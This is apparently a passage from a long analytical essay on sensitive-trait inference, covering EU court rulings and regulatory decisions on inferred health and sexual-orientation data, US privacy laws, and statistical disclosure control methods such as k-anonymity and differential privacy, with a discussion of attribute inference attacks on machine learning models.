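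Two judgments of the Court of Justice supported that description. In *YS* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in a residence permit file was not itself personal data, so an applicant had no right under data protection law to see it. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a script were personal data, but that a candidate could not use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam. In both cases the Court left the quality of the assessment to other areas of law. Wachter and Mittelstadt object that there may be no other law governing assessments by private companies.

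Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are difficult to verify and feed into important decisions. Before making such an inference, an organisation would have to explain

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

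The person could then contest an inference that she thought unreasonable.

The forum would fail on reliability, since about five in six of its labels are wrong. Even if a new model got nearly every label right, the forum would still fail on relevance, because pregnancy is not an acceptable reason for withholding job adverts. Mühlhoff would reach the same verdict on the forum, but would not allow a lender to make a well-founded, relevant prediction about an unwilling applicant, whereas Wachter and Mittelstadt would. Wachter and Mittelstadt's account also best serves the bank's customer in the EDPB's example, who wants to know why the bank rated her a high risk. Its main practical limit is that she can't contest the inference until she finds out it exists.

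### Collation or deduction

Since 2022, the Court of Justice has moved partway towards these writers' view. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, processing personal data "revealing" some protected traits, such as religious belief, and data "concerning" others, such as health. The law firm Baker McKenzie has summarised three rulings in which the Court rejected a narrow reading that would cover only data that state the trait.

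*OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian rule that required an ethics commission to publish officials' declarations of private interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. A partner's first name usually shows whether the official is in a same-sex relationship. The Court held that Article 9 covers data from which someone could work out a protected trait by comparison or deduction.

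*Meta Platforms* (2023) concerned records of people's visits to other companies' websites and apps, some of which dealt with health or religion. The Court said that Article 9 applies whether or not the company wanted to learn anything sensitive, and whether or not the information revealed is correct.

In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a pharmacy sold medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the orders as health data even though the medicines needed no prescription and a customer might have been buying them for somebody else. It reasoned that someone could use an order to connect a medicine and its uses to a person with a name or delivery address. A probability that the customer was the patient was enough, and the illness did not have to be serious.

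The Court ignored intent because Article 9 guards against risks to people's fundamental rights, and those risks do not depend on the company's aims. Someone who infers from the Lithuanian register that an official is gay may attack the official whatever the commission meant by publishing it, and whether or not the inference is true. There is also a practical reason to ignore accuracy, because if protection depended on the inference being true, a regulator would have to establish each complainant's real sexual orientation or state of health before acting, and so would have to expose the information the law protects. The Court's position on this point is close to Mühlhoff's. It also contrasts oddly with the treatment of faces, since Article 9 protects biometric data as such only if somebody processes them for the purpose of identification.

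In July 2026, the CJEU set a limit in *Case C-474/24* (*NADA Austria*), decided by its Grand Chamber, the larger bench that hears the Court's most important cases. Four athletes whom Austrian bodies had banned for doping wanted their names removed from public websites, which listed each athlete's name, sport, offence and ban. One body's press releases also named the prohibited substance. The athletes argued, among other things, that this information was health data.

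The Court repeated that data count as health data if they can reveal a person's health through an "intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". It held that a doping offence and a ban do not in principle reveal an athlete's health, and that even the name of a substance in the athlete's body is generally not enough. The name may be enough when combined with other information. The Court's example was an athlete who takes a prohibited substance because of a particular medical condition but has not applied for a therapeutic exemption. It left the Austrian court to check the facts.

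*NADA Austria* seems to differ from *Lindenapotheke* in how strongly the data point to a state of health. Somebody who buys hay fever tablets probably has hay fever, or lives with someone who does, whereas an athlete who takes steroids may only be trying to perform better. Baker McKenzie had concluded from the earlier rulings that it did not matter how likely anyone was to deduce a person's health from the data. That may still be right, but *NADA Austria* indicates that the data must be able to support the deduction. The Court did not say how strong the support has to be.

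The judgment suggests that a remark on the forum about the smell of onions would not be health data by itself. A post that also mentions giving up coffee and wine and worrying about soft cheese probably would be. The label "probably pregnant" is an easier case, because once the forum attaches it to an account, it is a statement about the account holder's health. Under *Meta Platforms*, this also applies to the 980 members who are not pregnant.

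A rule outside the GDPR could also protect the woman. Baker McKenzie points out that the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting adverts with profiles built on special category data, and that the ban has no exemptions. If the Act applied to the forum, the pram adverts would be unlawful even if she had agreed to them.

None of this protects people whom nobody can identify. Article 9 covers only personal data, and the GDPR defines health data as personal data that reveal somebody's health status. The Court has therefore widened the range of facts that count as sensitive without extending the law to more people. The analytics firm that cannot trace the forum's codes may still fall outside Article 9, whatever it infers, and a group has no claim under it. The Court does recognise injuries that involve no special category, but its reasoning in *NADA Austria* depends on the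 person being named. It described publishing an athlete's name and ban, without naming the substance, as a serious interference with privacy because it exposes the athlete to stigma.

### The fine over Grindr users' data

A Norwegian decision of October 2026 applied the inference test to people whom the company knew only by technical identifiers. Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people, sold advertising space through real-time bidding. This is an automatic auction, held while an advert loads, in which possible buyers receive information about the user. Xandr, an advertising technology company that Microsoft bought in 2022, ran part of this process.

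Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr NOK 92 million for unlawfully processing data about Grindr users, according to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). The authority found that Xandr had processed at least three facts about each user: an advertising ID (a code that marks a phone for advertisers), an IP address, and the fact that the person was using Grindr. None of these states a sexual orientation, but the authority held that they were data concerning sexual orientation, so Xandr needed the users' explicit consent. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. The fine is the highest data protection fine in Norway's history, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, the running coverage of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

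Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, describes the full 54-page decision. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020, and the decision covers July 2018 to April 2020. Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions. The authority replied that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. It also found that Xandr had deleted documentation while it knew it was under investigation. Xandr can still appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board.

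The finding about orientation has already survived one appeal, in the earlier case against Grindr. When the authority first announced that it would fine the app, Grindr argued that some of its users were straight or merely curious, so using the app did not reveal anybody's actual orientation (Fortune, 2021). The authority answered that being a Grindr user "strongly indicates" belonging to a sexual minority, according to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC*. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* (2025) reports that the appeal court agreed with the authority in October 2025 that Grindr had disclosed data about sexual orientation by sharing the app's ID with advertisers.

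The Xandr decision is good evidence that European regulators will treat an unstated trait as sensitive even when the company holds no names. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most people would infer that a Grindr user is gay without needing a computer. No regulator has yet shown the same confidence about a language model that guesses a stranger's orientation from remarks about films and holidays. Defenders of the identification view can also cite the decision in their favour, since an advertising ID is a persistent code that lets a company recognise the same person again.

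### What the regulators wanted to ban

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act would have required notice of biometric categorisation but did not ban any of it. In a joint opinion that June, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban, for companies as well as public authorities, on AI systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by ethnicity, gender, political orientation, sexual orientation or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination.

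The Charter's list includes disability, genetic features, language and age. The regulators' ban would have covered ethnic origin, gender, disability and other traits that the final Act's ban leaves out, which would have removed the awkward line between race and ethnic origin. Read literally, the regulators' version would also have banned the software that estimates customers' ages in tobacco shops, and perhaps the online age checks that some of the same regulators have since tolerated. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text named gender, ethnicity and citizenship status, but the final list omits them.

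Although the opinion was very broad, the regulators did not ask for an equivalent ban on inference from text. In 2021, few people expected a general chatbot to be able to deduce the same traits from a paragraph.

### The attempt to protect only what data "directly reveal"

In November 2025, the Commission came close to proposing that the EU undo the Court's case law as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law intended to reduce the burden on business. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* (2025) describes a leaked draft that would have limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a protected trait. A record of visits to a clinic or a political website would have lost the special protection still given to a statement such as "I am Muslim".

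Under the change, inferred traits would still have been personal data, but processing them would no longer have required an Article 9 exception. The same draft allowed companies to process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of their "legitimate interest", provided that people's own interests do not outweigh the company's. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 9, but if inferred religion had ceased to be sensitive data, a company might have been able to infer it from browsing history on that basis alone.

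The Commission dropped the new definition before publishing the package on 19 November 2025. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, said the next day that she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). Inferences therefore remain within Article 9 under the Commission's proposal.

Two other parts of the package could still weaken their protection. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. It also proposed an Article 9 exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system by accident. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the exceptions for sensitive data would weaken protection for inferred traits as well as explicit ones, especially in large and opaque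 systems.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council rejected the new definition of personal data but would allow sensitive data to be used, with safeguards, to train AI models and verify people biometrically. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

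The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May that predates the Council's adopted position, shows what such safeguards can look like. Its exception covers only sensitive data that a developer did not need and had tried to avoid. If deleting the data would take disproportionate effort, the developer must at least prevent the system from using it to infer outputs. The exception does not cover sensitive data that people supply in prompts. A forum that sends its members' posts to a language model to guess who is pregnant could not rely on the exception, because it is using the model specifically to infer sensitive data.

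The European Parliament had not voted on its position by mid-November 2026. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects it to do so in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate a final text. The outcome is hard to predict. The campaign group noyb graded more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament, and its *Ranking* (2026) puts the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, furthest towards reducing privacy rights, with the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left on the other side. The grades reflect noyb's own view of what counts as a reduction, but they suggest that the question of inferred data could be reopened before the package becomes law.

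### The United States

American law has no single counterpart to Article 9, but some of its rules deal with inference more explicitly than the GDPR does. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's traits, such as their preferences, characteristics, attitudes or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business generated them internally or drew them from public sources. The right to delete is narrower, because it covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. A Californian may therefore be able to find out that a company has inferred she is pregnant but be unable to have that inference deleted.

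California also lets consumers limit the use of their sensitive personal information, but only if a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about a consumer. In *Meta Platforms*, by contrast, the company's purpose made no difference.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) comes closer to what the four groups of writers wanted, though only for health. It protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future health status, including data that a business derives or extrapolates from other information, whether or not it uses an algorithm or machine learning. The Act counts inferring health data as collecting it, so a business must get consent before making such an inference, unless the inference is necessary for something the consumer has asked for. Consumers are protected even if they have not given a name, because a cookie ID or device identifier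 is enough to link information to them. Consumers can also sue over violations.

The state attorney general's guidance uses Target's pregnancy scores as an example. A record that somebody bought toiletries is not health data, but it becomes health data if the shop uses it to work out that the buyer is pregnant. On that reading, the cooking forum would have needed consent before running the model on posts by people in Washington.

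At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices. In 2024, it took action against several companies that trade in phone location data:

| Company | What the FTC alleged about sensitive traits |
|---|---|
| X-Mode | Built an audience for a clinical research company out of people who had visited certain specialist doctors and then a pharmacy |
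| Gravy Analytics | Sold inferences about health, religious views and political activities |
| Mobilewalla | Built audiences such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers, partly from data it received in advertising auctions |

The resulting orders restrict the companies' use of data about sensitive locations such as clinics and places of worship. They are settlements, so no court has ruled on the FTC's theory, and they bind only the companies that signed them.

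FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the claims against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla for selling precise location data without proper consent, but he disagreed that sorting people into sensitive categories was unfair in itself. In his view, the FTC Act does not limit the inferences a company may draw from data it has lawfully obtained. He became the agency's chair the following month, in January 2025, so the claim that the inference itself is the injury has weaker support in federal law than the orders suggest.

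### If almost all data are sensitive

Businesses object that the Court's test makes nearly everything sensitive. A surname suggests an ethnic origin, an order for halal meat suggests a religion, and a standing taxi booking to a hospital suggests an illness. Better models make the problem worse, because data that revealed nothing ten years ago may reveal a good deal to software that has learned how people with a given trait write and shop. If the category keeps growing, it will eventually no longer distinguish sensitive data from any other data.

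The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a business-funded think tank, made this objection in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026). It argued that an overly broad reading of Article 9 draws limited compliance resources away from the risks that matter to people. It wants the article to depend on "actual use, intent, and risk of harm" instead of the mere presence of sensitive attributes. CIPL fairly points out that efforts to reduce bias are at stake, since a company needs to know something about ethnicity to check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally.

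Part of the reply is that the category has limits. CIPL published its paper a month before *NADA Austria*, in which the CJEU held that even a banned drug in someone's blood is not by itself health data. Article 9's prohibition also has exceptions. People can give explicit consent, and governments can pass laws that allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The CJEU noted in *NADA Austria* that the Austrian body might be able to rely on such a law even if the press releases did contain health data.

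A test based on intent would also have let Xandr argue that it never wanted to know who was gay. That could well have been true, since its business was to fill advertising space. The danger came from how many other companies could receive the data and draw the obvious conclusion. Intent is easy to deny and hard for a regulator to prove, particularly against a company that deletes its records.

Actual use is a better criterion than intent, and Washington's approach shows how it could work. Data about toiletry purchases is treated as ordinary until somebody uses it to infer a pregnancy, after which the strict rules apply. This rule would cover the forum but not a shop that just sells soap. To also cover Xandr, it would have to apply to passing data to others who can readily make the inference. That would restore some of the breadth that CIPL objects to, but the rule would still be much narrower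 than one covering everything the data could reveal.

As the law stands, the exceptions in Article 9 do not fully answer the objection. After *Lindenapotheke*, a grocer who delivers halal meat may need the customer's explicit consent to record the order, even if the grocer keeps the address only until the van returns and infers nothing about anyone. Barocas and Nissenbaum, Mühlhoff, and Wachter and Mittelstadt would not condemn anything this grocer does.

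## The statistical view: attribute disclosure, and why some inference is called science

Statisticians were arguing about harmful inferences long before anyone could run a language model over a forum. A census office promises to keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes tables so that readers can draw conclusions about people. Disclosure control is the branch of statistics that looks for ways to publish data without revealing confidential facts.

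In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict definition of disclosure. A statistic discloses something about a person if it lets a reader determine a fact about them more accurately than would be possible without it (quoted in Cormode, 2018, *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*). This can happen without identifying anyone. For example, if a table raises a woman's estimate of the chance that her neighbour has diabetes from 8% to 30%, it has disclosed something about him.

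By the 1980s statisticians such as George Duncan and Diane Lambert were separating two risks. Identity disclosure means linking a published record to a particular person. Attribute disclosure means learning a new fact about a person from published data, whether or not anyone finds their record. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, complain that the older literature was careless about separating inferences that depend on a person's answers from those that would be possible if she had never answered. Several of these writers worked for the US Census Bureau, which has had to defend its methods in court, so the distinction matters to them in practice.

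### Ten patients with one illness

Suppose a hospital publishes its patient records without names, with ages in ten-year bands and postcodes shortened to a district. Ten of the patients are in their forties and live in the same district, and all ten records show diabetes. A woman in that district knows that her neighbour Martin is 46 and was a patient at the hospital last year. She cannot tell which of the ten records is his, so the hospital has prevented identity disclosure. But she can tell that he has diabetes, because all ten records show it, and this is attribute disclosure.

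The best-known rule for publishing such tables, k-anonymity, permits this. It requires at least k records to share each combination of quasi-identifiers, facts such as age and postcode that identify nobody alone but may do so together. The hospital's table could satisfy the rule with k = 10. The rule stops the neighbour from telling which record is Martin's, but it does not restrict the illness column. Computer scientists call her method the homogeneity attack.

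Replacing the records with totals would not help. The EDPB describes a chart that gives only the number of patients with each diagnosis, grouped by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three facts about a patient, and knows that the chart includes him, may be able to infer his diagnosis. In another example, a company surveys its staff anonymously and tells each manager only how many team members chose each score from 1 to 5. If the whole team took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that all of them are critical of the company.

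A stricter rule, l-diversity, limits how many records in a group may have the same sensitive value. In the simplified version that Cormode uses, the limit is one in l. With l = 2, at most five of the ten patients could have diabetes, so the neighbour could be no more than 50% sure that Martin does. However, l-diversity doesn't account for what the values mean or how common they are. Ten records that list ten different cancers are as diverse as possible, but the neighbour still learns that Martin has cancer. If 1% of the hospital's patients had HIV, a group in which five out of ten had it would pass with l = 2, but anyone who read the table would raise their estimate for each member from 1% to 50%.

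A third rule, t-closeness, addresses both problems by comparing each group with the whole table. The mix of illnesses in a group must be within a distance t of the mix among all patients, and the distance can be defined so that two cancers count as close. A group with five HIV patients out of ten would fail badly.

Each of these rules makes the data less useful, and a publisher that comes close to Dalenius's standard has little useful information left to publish. *Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) uses census data in which the most common occupation accounts for 7.5% of people and the rarest for 0.18%. No grouping of the records can achieve an l above 13, because the most common occupation would then make up too large a share of at least one group. Even with l = 13, a reader could become about 7.7% sure that someone has the rarest occupation, which is more than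 40 times its base rate. t-closeness has a more basic drawback. If every district must have about the same share of diabetics as the whole table, a researcher cannot use the table to find out that diabetes is more common in one district than another.

### Why Dalenius's goal is out of reach

In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed why no useful publication can guarantee Dalenius's standard. Her example concerns Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose somebody knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but doesn't know that average. If a survey then publishes it, that person can work out Gross's height. By Dalenius's standard the survey has disclosed her height, although she never took part in it. Dwork proved more generally that for any useful publication, there is some outside information that reveals nothing private by itself but does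 when combined with the publication.

Wang and colleagues doubt how much this proves in practice, because the outside information may already be the disclosure. Somebody who learns that a man takes HIV tests ten times as often as average has learned something private about him, whatever the average is. That is a fair criticism of the Gross example, but Dwork's point holds in more ordinary cases. Kifer and colleagues give the example of an American study that followed volunteers until 1972 and established that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer that knows a young woman smokes can use that finding to charge her more, even though she was born after the study ended and it cannot have contained her data. If the study breached her privacy, then most useful medical research breaches people's privacy too.

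### Differential privacy

Dwork and others proposed a standard that publishers could meet. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely if any one person's data were left out. In the formula given by Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, a procedure A is ε-differentially private if

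Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and O is any set of results the procedure might produce. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. D and D′ can swap places in the formula, so one person's data can't make a result much less likely either.

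The procedure has to involve chance, as Kifer and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary 52-year-old called Jessie. Suppose that a census office publishes the exact number of 52-year-old women in the data. The number is 523 with Jessie's answer and 522 without it, so anyone who knows about all the others can tell that she is one of them. The office therefore adds a random number to the count before publishing it, usually drawn from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 14, so if the published figure is 531, the true one could easily be either 522 or 523. An attacker who knew everybody else's answers, and thought it equally likely that Jessie was or wasn't in the count, could be at most 52.5% sure either way after seeing the published figure.

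Unlike k-anonymity's, this protection does not depend on what the attacker already knows. But it covers only what the attacker learns from Jessie's own record.

### Noisy counts that still reveal a trait

A statistical office might count 1,000 people in a group, such as the women in one age band and postcode, and find that 900 have some trait. It could then publish both counts, each with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. A person with the trait appears in both counts, so the combined ε is 0.2. Dividing the noisy count of people with the trait by the noisy group total gives an estimate of how common the trait is in the group.

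Wang and colleagues worked out how good the estimate is. If x is the size of the group, y is the number with the trait and b is 1/ε, the estimate has approximately

mean (y/x) × (1 + 2b²/x²) and variance (2b²/x²) × (1 + (y/x)²)

With these figures, the mean is 0.9002 and the standard deviation is 0.019, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.86 and 0.94. Anyone who knows that a woman belongs to the group can conclude that she very probably has the trait. The same calculation for other group sizes shows why the noise cannot prevent this inference.

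| People in the group | People with the trait | Standard deviation of the estimated rate | Largest change in the true rate if one person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.019 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.0019 | 0.00009 |

In each row, the noise is about 20 times as large as any one person's effect on the rate, so it hides every individual contribution equally well. But the estimate of the rate becomes ten times more precise with each row down the table. Wang and colleagues regard this precision as a failure, since someone who answers a hospital's questions trusts it to prevent accurate conclusions about her health. Dwork and her colleagues consider it the intended result, because hiding the rate would defeat the purpose of publishing the counts.

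### Science or breach

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, by Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, puts the position most bluntly, and Dwork is one of its signatories. The dispute was over a method that predicts people's ethnicity from their surnames and neighbourhoods. The signatories point out that the prediction for a woman would change if she moved across the country. They conclude that it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and that "it is not a privacy compromise, it is science".

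Kifer and colleagues make this position precise by asking what caused the inference. They compare two worlds. In one, the publisher runs its procedure on the real data, including Jessie's record. In the other, it first replaces her record with a fixed one unrelated to her, such as that of a 60-year-old man. Anything an attacker could infer about Jessie in the second world comes from other people's data, and Kifer and colleagues call it a statistical inference. An inference is a privacy breach if the attacker can make it only because Jessie's own record was in the data.

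The group of 1,000 passes this test easily, since the trait's rate is about 0.9 in both worlds. If the hospital replaced Martin's record, the neighbour would still see nine people in their forties from her district, all with diabetes, and would reasonably suspect that he had it too. But if he had been in hospital for a broken leg, the table would have shown nine cases of diabetes and one fracture. Her strong suspicion is therefore a statistical inference, but the step from suspicion to certainty is a breach. The test suits statistical agencies because it isolates the part of the problem they can solve.

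Cormode accepts all the mathematics but disputes the conclusion. He tested how well an attacker could predict people's private facts from nothing but differentially private counts. The attacker collects noisy counts of how often each ordinary fact, such as a level of education, occurs together with each value of the private one. To guess a stranger's occupation, the attacker takes how common each possible occupation is, multiplies that by how common each of the stranger's known facts is among people who do that job, and chooses the occupation with the highest result. This is a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest in machine learning. It needs few counts, so it can tolerate a good deal of noise.

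Cormode tested the method on a census-like survey of about 30,000 adults and a 1997 survey of about 10,000 internet users. It predicted occupation, marital status and income better than guessing the most common answer would, and it kept some accuracy even at ε = 0.01, a very strict privacy setting. The classifier's confidence scores also showed which predictions were likely to be right. Its confidence was above 80% for the marital status of a quarter of the adults and the occupation of 17% of the internet users, and such predictions were right up to 85% of the time. Guessing the most common answer would have been right for 45% of the adults and 23% of the internet users.

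Cormode also ran the classifier on adults whose data he had kept out of the counts, and it did about as well on them. Defenders of the causal test would say this proves their point, since people who contributed nothing cannot have lost anything by contributing. Cormode draws the opposite lesson, because an attacker who is confident that he knows a stranger's secret doesn't care whether the stranger took part in the survey, yet could not have learned the secret without it. Cormode imagines a genetic study that cost millions and involved many participants. No attacker would pay for such a study to learn about one person, but he can use the results for free once they are published.

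The two sides agree about what can be inferred from the data but mostly answer different questions. Kifer and colleagues ask what a woman risks by filling in her census form. Their test is the right one for her decision, because staying out of the census would not stop anyone from making statistical guesses about her. Cormode asks what she risks once the census is published, which is a question for the government.

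The argument about moving house is weaker than the causal test. When a landlord turns a woman away because of her predicted ethnicity, she still has the surname and address the prediction was based on, so it doesn't help her that the prediction would change if she moved.

Nanayakkara and Hullman describe a similar gap between the theory and what people expect of it. Differential privacy limits relative risk, meaning how much more an attacker can learn because a person's data were included. Many people more naturally think about absolute risk, such as the chance that somebody correctly guesses their race. Nanayakkara and Hullman accept that banning statistical inference would stop most science, but suggest that policymakers worried about such guesses combine differential privacy with other measures, including rules on how people may use data.

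### Do attacks on models beat a plain guess?

The same dispute affects how researchers test machine learning models. In this literature, "attribute inference attack" usually has a narrower meaning than "attribute inference" does elsewhere. The target is a person whose record is in the model's training data. The attacker knows most of the record and uses the model to infer the rest.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether access to a model lets an attacker infer more than imputation would. Imputation is the routine statistical practice of filling gaps in data by looking at similar records, and it doesn't require the model. They trained neural networks on 50,000 records each from a Texas hospital dataset and an American census dataset. The hospital model predicted which surgical procedure a patient had undergone. An attacker who knew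 everything in a patient's record except ethnicity could try each possible ethnicity and see which made the model most confident in the patient's actual procedure.

| Share of correct guesses | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospital: gender | Hospital: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common answer | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation, without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
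| Best attack using the model's answers | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The best attack, which itself used imputation, gained between one and five percentage points over imputation alone. Several earlier attacks did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that these attacks mostly exploit what the model has learned about the population, and that they put people in the training data at no more risk than people outside it.

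They found an exception when the attacker could look inside the model. Their new attack finds the ten artificial neurons whose activity is most closely associated with the trait and ranks patients by how active those neurons are. In a population that was 28% Hispanic, they checked how many of the 100 patients ranked most likely to be Hispanic actually were. An attacker with 5,000 similar records to learn from was right for 60% to 64% of them, with or without the model. With only 50 records, imputation, which does not use the model, was right for 24%, no better than picking patients at random, while the new attack was right for 50%. A model can therefore teach an attacker things about a population that the attacker could not have learned otherwise, much as in Cormode's genetic study. Training the model with differential privacy did not remove this risk, because the attack relies on patterns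 that many records share.

Whether an attack looks alarming depends heavily on the baseline. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives the example of an attacker who predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. That looks like a serious leak compared with a coin toss, but if 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has learned nothing about any of them from the data.

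The US Census Bureau ran into this problem when it defended its switch to differential privacy. In 2021, responding to a lawsuit by Alabama, its chief scientist John Abowd reported how well an attacker could infer people's race and ethnicity from the published 2010 census. A year later, Francis showed that an attacker would do even better by assuming that everyone belonged to the majority group on their block. In 2023 the Bureau's researchers excluded people who matched their block's majority from a revised analysis. They could then predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision (positive predictive value) for 0.3% of the population.

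That small share amounts to roughly 900,000 people, about whom a statistical guess would have been wrong. Differential privacy is best understood as protecting these people. It hides how someone differs from her neighbours, but does little for someone who is typical of them.

Francis argues that earlier measures also missed real risks because they averaged over everyone. An attacker who is right about 2 people in 50, and knows which 2, has a low average accuracy but has still exposed those people. Francis's measure therefore includes recall, here the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a prediction. It also uses a tougher baseline, the best prediction anyone could make from the original data after removing the target's record. On a moderately anonymised dataset, more than a quarter of the attacks were risky by this measure but safe by the earlier method.

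### What this means for large models

A language model that guesses a stranger's traits from her writing relies on population patterns, as Cormode's classifier did. GPT-4 could place the commuter in Melbourne because many people had written about hook turns, and it would have done so even if any one of them had not. Developers can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much each text can change it and adding noise to every adjustment. This makes the model less likely to reproduce somebody's own posts, but it would not prevent the guess about the commuter, because the model would still learn what Melbourne drivers have in common.

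Choosing a smaller ε would not solve the problem either. Under differential privacy, removing k people's data together can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^(kε). For 100 people at ε = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which is effectively no limit. A guarantee strict enough to hide what thousands of drivers share would prevent the model from learning anything general from them. Differential privacy therefore does not remedy the tyranny of the minority, in which a few people's disclosures expose everyone who resembles them.

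The causal test is also easy to misapply to the cooking forum. If the pregnant woman's posts were removed from the model's training data, the model would still label her "probably pregnant", so the company that trained it has not breached her privacy in Kifer and colleagues' sense. But the forum also gave the model her posts as input, and without them there would be no label. The argument that learning from populations is science justifies finding the link between pregnancy and a dislike of coffee, but not the forum's use of that link to reach a conclusion about a particular woman and act on it.

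The test is hard to run for people whose posts may have been in the training data. For each person, it would mean training a second model without their data and comparing the two, which is far too expensive for a large model. The test is simpler for anything written after training ended, since the model cannot have learned from it.

### The EU's tests for anonymous data

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the EDPB, published an opinion with three tests for anonymised data. The tests are whether anyone could still single out an individual, link records about the same person, or infer information about someone. Francis points out that the opinion gave no guidance on how much inference is too much. Read strictly, the inference test resembles Dalenius's standard, and the smoking study would fail that test.

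The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 update that opinion. They keep three criteria, now called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The main change is that only a "specific and meaningful" inference counts against the data. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. A specific inference is meaningful only if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data under examination, and goes beyond what anyone could obtain from general knowledge or data about the population.

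This is close to the causal test. Where nobody can trace how an inference came about, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, with and without the person's record, and checking whether the inference can still be made without it. If the original records no longer exist, an organisation can instead try to show that general knowledge would have been enough to make the inference. In one example, a company publishes a total of €550,000 for its engineers' salaries. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five on one team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. That inference depends on his salary, so the published total fails the criterion for readers who can see the internal report.

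When a bank applies a pattern in old loan records to a new applicant, this does not count against the anonymity of those records, because the applicant was never in them. The draft treats AI models in the same way. If someone prompts a model with facts about a person and obtains new information about them, this counts against the model's anonymity only if the inference is meaningful, and a guess that relies on general patterns would not be.

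The draft does not conclude that such guesses are harmless or unregulated. In its simplest example, the statement "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous, but if somebody infers from it that a man called Connor likes green, that inference is personal data. By the same reasoning, a language model could be anonymous with respect to the woman on the forum while the label it attached to her account was personal data about her health. The European regulators have thus accepted the statisticians' argument about datasets and models but have not extended it to conclusions about individuals.

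The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the wording may still change. The with-and-without comparison has no obvious cut-off. Removing one record from 1,000 barely affects a conclusion about the group, but removing Martin's from ten reduces certainty to strong suspicion. The draft refers to a "significantly different" belief but does not specify how large the difference must be.

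## What models can infer from text

Each of the three positions depends partly on how accurate the inferences are. If a model's guesses about the woman on the cooking forum are worthless, she may still stop seeing the job adverts, but nobody has learned anything about her. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that people's Facebook Likes could predict sensitive attributes, including sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion and political views.

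### The 2023 Reddit experiment

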